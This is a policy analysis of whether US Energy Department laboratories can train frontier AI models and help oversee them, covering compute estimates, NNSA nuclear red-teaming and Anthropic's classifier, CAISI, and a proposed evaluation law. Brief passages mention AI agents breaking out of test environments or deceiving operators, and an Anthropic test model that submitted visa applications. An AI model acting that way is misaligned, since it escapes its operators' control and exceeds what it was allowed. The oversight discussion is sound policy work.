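Utilization, the share of a machine's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, is usually well below 100 percent. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports 32 percent utilization on Frontier with a trillion-parameter model.

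Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

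Frontier has a 16-bit peak of 14.4 exaflops, so at 32 percent utilization it would perform about 4.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 1.09 × 10^8 seconds, or 3.4 years. The table applies the same utilization to other machines.

| Machine | Peak at 16 bits, exaflops | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10 | 12 months | 5 years |
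| Frontier | 14.4 | 8 months | 3.4 years |
| El Capitan | 44 | 12 weeks | 14 months |
| El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier and Lux combined | about 100 | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| Solstice with Blackwell chips (planned) | about 240 | 15 days | 11 weeks |
| DOE's advertised fleet (mostly planned) | about 450 | 8 days | 6 weeks |
| Colossus 2 (private) | about 1,460 | 2.5 days | 12 days |

DOE's fleet is advertised at four zettaflops, based on Nvidia's best 4-bit figure for its Blackwell chips. The estimate here uses about 450 exaflops because a Blackwell chip's 16-bit speed is only about a ninth of that figure. Using the full four zettaflops in the formula would give a training time of less than five days for a Grok 4-sized run.

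Lockwood estimates that training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would occupy Frontier for at least three to six months, which provides a check on the method. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. With 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or three months on Frontier at 32 percent utilization. Lockwood says Meta's own run took 54 days.

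These times are approximate. Training partly at 8 bits would shorten them on most of the machines, and Solstice would be faster with Vera Rubin chips. But utilization usually falls as a run spreads over more chips, so 32 percent is a high estimate for a whole machine.

El Capitan could therefore train a model as large as many of 2026's Claude models in about three months, if the NNSA stopped using it for nuclear weapons work. A Grok 4-sized run on Frontier would be impractical because it would take up more than half of the machine's working life, which the timeline in DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) shows extending into a sixth year.

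### Why the laboratories can't simply pool their machines

The combined rows in the table show what separate computers could do if they worked as one, which is difficult. Developers usually speed up training by running copies of a model on different groups of chips. Each copy learns from different text, and after every step the copies exchange corrections, called gradients, to stay identical. The next step normally has to wait for this exchange.

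For a trillion-parameter model, the gradients take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Dash and colleagues spread each copy of their largest model over 512 processors, each able to send 25 gigabytes per second to another part of Frontier. At that rate, one copy could send its gradients to another in about 0.16 seconds. Sending them between laboratories over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which is fast for a long-distance connection, would take 40 seconds. Developers can compress the data or synchronize less often, but they then have to make sure the model still learns as well.

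The laboratories also use different chips. Engineers would have to tune the software separately for AMD and Intel chips, and divide the work so that the slower site did not delay the other. El Capitan runs classified work and could not simply join an open network.

Companies plan to train across several sites. Microsoft's Fairwater is a 450-megawatt design with hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network, and the company wants to link several of them (Lockwood 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). Microsoft can choose the chips, software and connections for that purpose, but DOE would have to link computers that different offices bought years apart for other work.

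### Large models on Frontier and Aurora

Researchers have shown that parts of the laboratories' machines can train large models efficiently. In 2023, Dash and colleagues tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters on Frontier and reached utilization of 38, 36 and 32 percent respectively, which was respectable given how little software existed for AMD chips. The standard training programs were written for Nvidia chips, so the team had to convert code, work with AMD on missing packages and search for settings that did not run out of memory.

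They ran the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps, enough to measure speed but far too few to produce a useful model. They used 4 percent of Frontier's accelerators. Using much more of the machine would require processing more text in each step, and they warned that very large batches could stop a model from learning properly.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that scaling efficiency fell as researchers used more of Frontier. This measure, which compares each accelerator's speed in a large run with its speed in a small one, was 88 percent on 4,096 accelerators and 79 percent on 8,192, but only 53.5 percent on 16,384, where communication took up much more of the time. That last doubling raised total speed by only about 35 percent. If efficiency fell as far on the whole of Frontier, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than 15 months instead of eight.

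Argonne's AuroraGPT was more ambitious because its goal was a working scientific model. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that Argonne had started training a trillion-parameter model on 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes and planned to use more over time. In January 2025, Rick Stevens called training language models for science "a big target for Aurora" (insideHPC, *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, 2025). Argonne paid for the project from a fund it sets aside for its own research (Thakur, *AuroraGPT*, 2025), so the budget was probably tiny compared with a frontier developer's.

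The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* page shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly one six-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The project also developed tools that other scientists can use, including training software and a service for running models (Foreman 2025, *AuroraGPT*). These tools may be worth more to Argonne than the model, since companies and universities had already released many models of that size.

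The strongest recent evidence from Aurora comes from Intel, which made its chips and employs all the researchers involved. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training models that use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less arithmetic than ordinary models of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter model, which uses 1.3 billion parameters at a time, was trained on a full 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.0 percent on nine standard tests, close to the 68.5 percent of a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI. This is good evidence that the software and hardware worked correctly over a long run.

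They also trained a 220-billion-parameter model, but on only 100 billion tokens. In separate speed tests with this model, scaling efficiency stayed at around 90 percent on up to 6,144 accelerators.

| Experiment | Machine | Parameters | Accelerators, share of machine | Efficiency | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, 2023 | Frontier | 1 trillion | 1,536 (4%) | 32% utilization | 10 steps |
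| *Democratizing AI*, 2025 | Frontier | 5 to 320 billion | up to 16,384 (43%) | 53.5% scaling at the largest size | Speed tests |
| Vooturi and colleagues, 2026 | Aurora | 7 billion | 1,536 (2%) | Not comparable | 4 trillion tokens |
| Vooturi and colleagues, 2026 | Aurora | 220 billion | up to 6,144 (10%) | about 90% scaling | 100 billion tokens |

The two kinds of efficiency in the table measure different things. A run could have 90 percent scaling efficiency and still use a small share of each chip's peak speed, if each chip was nearly as slow when the run used only a few chips.

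None of these experiments, including AuroraGPT, combined a very large model with a full course of training. Many of the hardest problems appear in such runs, because rare faults have time to occur and a model that learned well for weeks can suddenly get worse. The Aurora results are also better evidence of the abilities of Intel's engineers than of Argonne's, although Argonne provided the machine and support.

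### Queues, purchases and people

Research groups submit jobs to a laboratory supercomputer's scheduler, which starts each one when enough of the machine is free. Most jobs end within hours. This keeps an expensive machine busy and lets hundreds of teams use it, but a frontier developer needs the same chips continuously for days, weeks or months.

Lockwood, who supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft, says that work is very different. The chips are often new, and engineers run into undocumented errors. The developer pays for the chips even when training isn't running, so specialists have to watch the hardware and software around the clock.

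The laboratories' usual software handles node failures poorly. In a conventional supercomputer job spread over 100,000 GPUs, one failed node stops the whole job, which then has to restart from its last saved state. In *HPC In An AI World*, Lockwood calls for software that replaces the failed node and rebuilds its part of the work while the rest of the job waits. He argues that the laboratories' attachment to the scheduler Slurm prevents this.

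Vooturi and colleagues found a less radical solution. They start a run with spare nodes, and when a node fails, the run restarts automatically with a replacement, so no one has to restart it by hand. They also check for nodes that keep running but produce invalid numbers, and keep two saved copies in case a failure ruins one. A laboratory could also reserve a whole machine for one training run, but that would displace other research.

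Purchasing is harder to change. Oak Ridge took four years to go from Summit, with hundreds of petaflops, to the exascale Frontier, while Microsoft made the same jump in less than two, by Lockwood's account. He also criticizes the laboratories' hundred-page contracts and year-long acceptance tests. In his view, AI companies start using a new machine as soon as they can and work with their suppliers to fix the problems.

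That speed is valuable because AI hardware improves and spreads quickly. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that continued, the world would add about 40 times as much capacity each quarter at the end of a four-year purchase as at the start. DOE can move faster when it buys chips already on sale, as it did for Lux, but Discovery is due four years after Oak Ridge asked for bids.

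Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than the annual budget of DOE's Office of Science.

The laboratories also compete with those companies for staff. Their contractors can pay more than the civil service scale but cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. Lockwood thinks incentives are also part of the problem. Laboratory researchers often advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while engineers at AI companies get credit for making products work. A laboratory engineer who spends three months keeping someone else's training run going may get little credit for it at the next review.

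In *Government's role in AI*, Lockwood suggests that laboratories could either plan for constant turnover, as they do with postdoctoral researchers, or attract people with sabbaticals and joint appointments. He does not say how many AI specialists have left, but he left a DOE laboratory himself, partly because he thought it was out of step with the technology industry.

### How much supercomputing experience transfers

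Oak Ridge's record is the best evidence that the laboratories can build and run frontier AI clusters. It has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four was the fastest in the world in its time, according to OLCF. Its engineers have repeatedly connected, powered and cooled thousands of new accelerators.

The Frontier supercomputer uses high-temperature water cooling, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* (2024). Warm water can release its heat to outside air with less refrigeration, which saves power. Many private data centers have also moved to liquid cooling because recent AI chips run so hot.

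Networking experience also transfers, because in many simulations thousands of chips calculate for a moment, exchange results and start the next step together, much as they do in AI training. Dash and colleagues used their knowledge of Frontier's network to decide where to put the parts of a model, keeping those that communicate most often on the same node, where connections are fastest.

Suppliers also benefit from the laboratories' experience. In Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*, Kyle Lamb, a former Los Alamos engineer now at the storage company VAST Data, calls DOE a "proving ground" for companies that want to show their products work at scale. VAST works with DOE, so Lamb has a reason to praise it, but suppliers do benefit from a customer that finds faults before others do.

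Lockwood also works for VAST Data and is much more skeptical. He says 50 megawatts "sounds big to the government, but it's not for industry." In his *CLSAC talk track*, he explains that a single building at a large company's data center supports 30 to 50 megawatts, and that companies fill whole campuses with such buildings. Running Frontier therefore prepares a laboratory well for running one building, but less well for connecting 20 of them or arranging a gigawatt of electricity.

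Supporters could answer that the laboratories do not need to match a gigawatt campus to do useful AI work. They could cite Lockwood's own recent argument that developers now get more from better training methods than from ever larger machines. His main example is a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 at 15 times the per-token price of its mainstream model and withdrew within months. He infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, which was much more successful, on a smaller and older machine. He also examined about two dozen recent training runs and found that developers seemed to prefer runs of hours or days on clusters of moderate size.

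If Lockwood is right, the size of DOE's machines is less of a handicap than it looked in 2024. But smarter methods come from researchers who try many ideas, and the laboratories are short of those people too. Lockwood called his account part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. He attributed the giant clusters under construction in 2025 mostly to earlier decisions, but that does not explain why OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease 8 gigawatts of capacity, partly for frontier training.

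The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing a developer needs. Researchers test many smaller models beforehand, and afterward they may generate more training data or run the model for millions of users. This is why Anthropic's $10 billion quarter is compatible with a modest 10^26 operations per model. A laboratory with only enough computing for the final run could not also do the experiments that make that run worthwhile.

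Other experts want DOE to stop trying to imitate the companies. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026) propose a national effort to design computers that use about a hundredth of the energy of frontier AI data centers to produce the same trusted scientific results. They suggest that many smaller machines might do this better than one giant installation. The effort would make good use of the laboratories' experience in designing hardware and software together.

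Lockwood objects that paying for special designs would be "swimming upstream with more conviction." He would rather have scientists adapt their methods to the hardware that AI companies buy, as he argued in his response to FASST. His approach is cheaper and would let DOE benefit from industry's spending, but it could leave out problems that still need 64-bit arithmetic.

### Building, operating and training

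The laboratories can specify and install AI machines that use tens of megawatts, and have done so several times. Argonne's planned Solstice system, at 100 megawatts or more, would be several times larger than anything they have built. Nvidia and Oracle could supply much of the missing experience, but completing Solstice with their help would be weaker evidence of what Argonne could build alone. The laboratories seem unable to build a cluster as large as the biggest private ones unless Congress or a company pays for it.

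The laboratories' supercomputing experience transfers best to operating a cluster. Engineers who keep Frontier running already know a great deal about cooling, networks and failing chips. They would still need more staff on call and software that recovers quickly from failures, and DOE would have to let one project occupy a machine for weeks. Lux can test some of this on a small scale. Solstice would be a much larger test, but only if Argonne ran it instead of Oracle.

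**Training.** The laboratories have shown the least ability in training. They have published useful work on training methods, but the largest known private run used thousands of times more computing than any model they have completed. Gil told Power Magazine that DOE wants to customize frontier models for science, which suits the laboratories' data and scientific expertise much better than competing with the companies that make those models. If DOE wants to show that it can train large models itself, finishing a 100-billion-parameter model on several trillion tokens would be more convincing than another short test with a trillion parameters.

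## Can the laboratories oversee frontier AI?

Testing a frontier model takes far less computing than training one. A single server in Oak Ridge's Lux can hold a very large model. The laboratories could therefore help the government oversee AI companies without computing clusters as large as the companies' own. They also have staff with security clearances, heavily guarded buildings, and experts on the weapons a model might help someone build.

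How much the laboratories can help depends on the kind of oversight. They already test models and protect the weights of models on their own machines, but they do almost nothing to verify how private companies use their computers or to enforce rules on those companies.

| Kind of oversight | What the laboratories do now | What they could do | Missing legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Test some models for nuclear risk and take part in CAISI's evaluations | Run classified tests on every leading model before release | Power to make a developer submit its model |
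| Securing weights | Guard the models on their own classified machines | Attack companies' defenses to find weaknesses, and help vet staff | Power to set security rules for private data centers |
| Verifying how computing is used | Keep records of the jobs on their own machines | Check a developer's records by repeating parts of a training run | Right to see the records or inspect the computers |
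| Enforcing rules | Nothing | Give a regulator technical evidence | A law with rules and penalties |

### Nuclear tests and the Anthropic classifier

Companies most need the government's help when testing what their models know about nuclear weapons. Much of the information about weapon design is classified under the Atomic Energy Act. Company staff therefore often cannot tell whether a model's answer is correct, or even which questions would be revealing, but the NNSA has people who can.

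The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, reports that NNSA specialists red-teamed several versions in a Top Secret Amazon Web Services cloud that DOE was already using. After a year of tests, the NNSA and the laboratories helped Anthropic build a classifier, a small AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or concerning.

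The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested the classifier on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. They repeated the process to improve the classifier.

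Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about nuclear weapons. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published figures come from about 300 of them, the classifier missed about 11 prompts about nuclear weapons, and the test included only about 80 harmless ones.

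Eighty harmless conversations are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have more than a 40 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason, so even with a 1 percent error rate, most of the conversations it flagged would be harmless. If 100 of a million such conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

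The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The published figures date from August 2025, so they do not measure how well the classifier works with the much more capable models of late 2026.

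Some people doubt that chatbots add much to the nuclear danger. The basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without AI, as the WIRED article pointed out. A country also needs uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. The tests are still a useful, inexpensive way to find out whether a model gives dangerous help, but they cover a small part of the concerns about frontier AI. They would not reveal whether an AI agent might break out of a test environment or deceive its operators.

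OpenAI's best-known arrangement with the NNSA laboratories mainly lets them use its models. In January 2025 the company agreed to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three NNSA laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Researchers who use a model every day learn a lot about its strengths and failures, but that gives them no say over what OpenAI releases to the public. Little is public about how the laboratories used the models in 2026.

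### CAISI and the laboratories' supporting role

CAISI, in the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main tester of frontier models. The laboratories contribute through TRAINS, a task force of government experts that CAISI convenes. DOE and ten of its laboratories have been members since the group started in November 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

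In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with those three companies. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do as well as how reliably it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which the laboratories can provide, but the companies' participation is voluntary.

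CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, one director lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. By August it had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

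In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

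Presidential instructions to DOE on AI testing have become weaker. In October 2024 President Biden told DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. The memorandum that replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), makes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of national intelligence responsible for standard test methods. It involves DOE in planning an AI "test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. It does not forbid the NNSA to continue testing AI models for nuclear risks.

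A separate executive order that month started a program to test models' hacking abilities. It assigned the classified benchmarks to the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also provides for a government review of a model before release if the company agrees. DOE is not one of the three agencies in charge, although its laboratories have cybersecurity experts who could help.

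### Guarding model weights

The laboratories have protected nuclear secrets for eighty years, and much of that experience applies to model weights. Protecting either requires vetting staff who have access, isolating networks, and having guards stop people from carrying storage devices out of the building. Venado is a useful precedent because it runs a company's model on a classified government network.

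Commercial data centers are harder to protect in this way because their models have to serve millions of customers over the internet, while a weapons computer can stay offline. Engineers also update commercial models often, and copies run at many sites. The laboratories' strictest methods would suit a model that a company keeps for internal research better than one it sells to the public.

The June memorandum gave DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The agencies could share threat intelligence, conduct joint red-team exercises, help vet employees and help improve data center security. The deadline passed in October, and DOE has not publicly named any companies it is helping under the memorandum.

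A company can refuse this help, and the security standards that would have bound tenants on federal land lapsed with President Biden's order. DOE does have legal authority over classified nuclear information, including some that private citizens produce. It is unsettled how far that authority would reach if a commercial model produced a weapon design, but the authority would not let DOE set general security rules for AI companies.

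### Checking how companies use their computers

A government that set rules for large training runs would need a way to check whether companies followed them. If a developer promised not to train a model above a certain size without telling the government, inspectors would have to know how many chips the developer had and how it was using them.

One way to check a training run is to repeat part of it. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model. An inspector could choose two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them on trusted computers, and see whether the result matches the second copy. Small differences in rounding would prevent an exact match, so the inspector would need similar chips and a rule for how close the match must be. The inspector would also have to account for every chip's time, or the developer could run an undeclared job alongside the declared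 one.

The laboratories have the machines and secure rooms for such checks. The NNSA laboratories have also long worked on arms control, building sensors that detect nuclear explosions and developing ways to track uranium and plutonium. AI computing is harder to monitor from a distance because the same chips can train a model one day and run one for customers the next.

Electricity use is a weak clue for the same reason. It can show that a cluster is busy, but it reveals much less about what the cluster is doing. Runs are also becoming short compared with the usual time between inspections. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

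The laboratories can fully monitor the computers they operate. Oak Ridge knows which projects use Lux and for how long, and it can refuse or stop a job. But the leading developers train their models elsewhere, and DOE cannot demand their records.

### Does owning the land help?

DOE's leases might seem to provide that missing access. If OpenAI trains frontier models in buildings on federal land at Portsmouth, the government is in some sense its landlord and could set conditions.

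Owning the land by itself gives DOE very little information. A landlord walking through a data center sees racks, cables and cooling pipes, but cannot tell what the chips are calculating. DOE could estimate the site's capacity from building plans and power use, but Epoch AI already makes such estimates for campuses on private land using satellite images and permits.

With the right terms, a lease can extend oversight well beyond the site itself. Under the evaluation agreement in President Biden's revoked order, a company that used one federal data center to serve its main products would have had to open those products to testing, even if it had trained them on private land.

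The published terms for Portsmouth and Paducah include nothing comparable, though the leases themselves may contain conditions that DOE has not made public.

Even a strict clause might achieve little at Portsmouth. DOE's tenant is SB Energy, so the department's conditions would bind OpenAI only if SB Energy passed them on. OpenAI could also put its most sensitive work on the private part of the campus or at another site.

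DOE has the most leverage before it signs a lease. At Savannah River, Amentum is negotiating with the NNSA, which also has the government staff who test AI models for nuclear risks. The NNSA could require any AI company that later moves in to submit its models for evaluation. A demanding clause might make a tenant harder to find, since companies can build on private land without such a requirement, and the NNSA would bear the consequences.

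### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A Senate bill would give DOE the power, which it now lacks, to compel cooperation. Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29, 2025. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, the senators argue that AI's risks are growing unchecked and that developers should have to give DOE information before releasing a new system.

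The bill would give DOE 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, give DOE the code, training data, weights and design details. DOE would offer classified tests, including attacks by skilled red teams, and send each developer a report on the risks it found. The tests would look for loss of control, deception by the model, threats to infrastructure, and use as a weapon. The bill also lists serious harm to civil liberties, competition and the labor market.

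Under the bill, a developer that refused to cooperate could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. The minimum fine is small for the largest companies, at about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent each day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on release would hurt them much more than the minimum fine.

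But the ban depends only on whether the developer has taken part and given DOE what it asked for, not on whether the model passes the tests. If the tests showed that a model could help design a weapon, DOE could recommend safeguards and warn Congress, but the developer could still release the model.

Congress would have to decide on anything stronger. Within 360 days, DOE would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options for standards and licensing. The plan would have to propose ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, which is the closest the bill comes to verifying how companies use their machines. DOE would also have to propose ways to manage artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including possible nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

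The bill's computing threshold is outdated. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not exceed it, so the bill would exempt them however capable they were. DOE could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. In the meantime, better training methods could keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) argues that requiring AI developers to provide information, and fining those that refuse, would amount to regulation in practice, even though the bill gives DOE no formal authority to regulate them. It adds that this would probably grow into formal regulation. The review also notes that the bill provides no new money, so DOE would have to pay for the testers out of existing programs. A staff as small as CAISI's would struggle to examine the code and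 training data of several large companies.

Collecting the weights of every leading American model in one program would also make DOE an even more attractive target for foreign spies. The laboratories are better prepared to resist spying than most agencies, but it would often be safest to test a model where it already is rather than make another copy.

As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed the bill's last action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. There has been no sign of a vote since then. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

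Even if the legislation passed, federal officials at DOE headquarters would have to make the decisions, because most laboratory staff work for contractors and federal policy reserves acts such as imposing a fine for government employees. The laboratories could supply the tests and evidence. DOE already has some enforcement experience from its efficiency standards for refrigerators and other appliances.

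### The October 2026 task force

President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. His June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity expressly disclaims any power to require a license or advance approval for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In September, AI executives at the White House signed a pledge that he has called "morally binding."

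On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI.

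The laboratories do not seem to have a role in the Super Intelligence Force, and none of its four leaders comes from the Energy Department. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the companies' pledge, and that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system through which AI companies report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which has little to do with the laboratories' expertise in weapons.

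The laboratories may still contribute indirectly. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." The laboratories know a lot about the first two. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the laboratories have nothing to help enforce yet.

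### Promoter, landlord and tester

If DOE became an overseer, it would have to judge companies it is trying to help succeed. It leases land for their data centers, accepts their computing credits and depends on their models for Genesis. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed Genesis agreements with it, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025).

At Portsmouth, DOE expects rent and cleanup help from a project that relies on OpenAI's revenue. If the department's NNSA testers found a serious danger in an OpenAI model and the company had to delay its release, the project could suffer. There is no public evidence that DOE has softened or suppressed a test result, but the nuclear results are mostly secret, so outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had.

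The testers and the promoters work in different parts of DOE, which helps somewhat. The NNSA runs the nuclear tests, while the under secretary for science directs Genesis. But both answer to the energy secretary, and political appointees make the main decisions about Genesis, as the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* points out.

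Leaving the job with CAISI would not remove the conflict. Its parent agency, NIST, joined the Genesis Mission in August (NIST, 2026). Some of its officials are due to report to Kratsios, who coordinates other agencies' work on Genesis. The Commerce Department also helped announce the Portsmouth campus and may become part owner of its gas plants.

The main reply to this objection is that nobody can test frontier AI well from a distance. Evaluators need access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and engineers who can explain odd results, and companies are more willing to provide these to people they trust. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation can work but that safety and public trust also require companies to collaborate with the government. The nuclear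 classifier supports the point, because Anthropic could not have written the list of warning signs without the NNSA, which could not have tried the classifier on real conversations without Anthropic.

That justifies sharing models, data and staff time. It justifies rent and free computing credits much less well, since the NNSA did not need them in order to build the classifier. Congress could fund the testers separately and let them report directly to Congress, so that their budget would not depend on the success of Genesis or the leases.

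It could also require them to publish what they safely can. The Associated Press compared CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which makes its data public and sets national safety standards. Nuclear test questions have to stay secret, but the NNSA could still publish which models it tested, when, and whether the developers fixed the problems it found.
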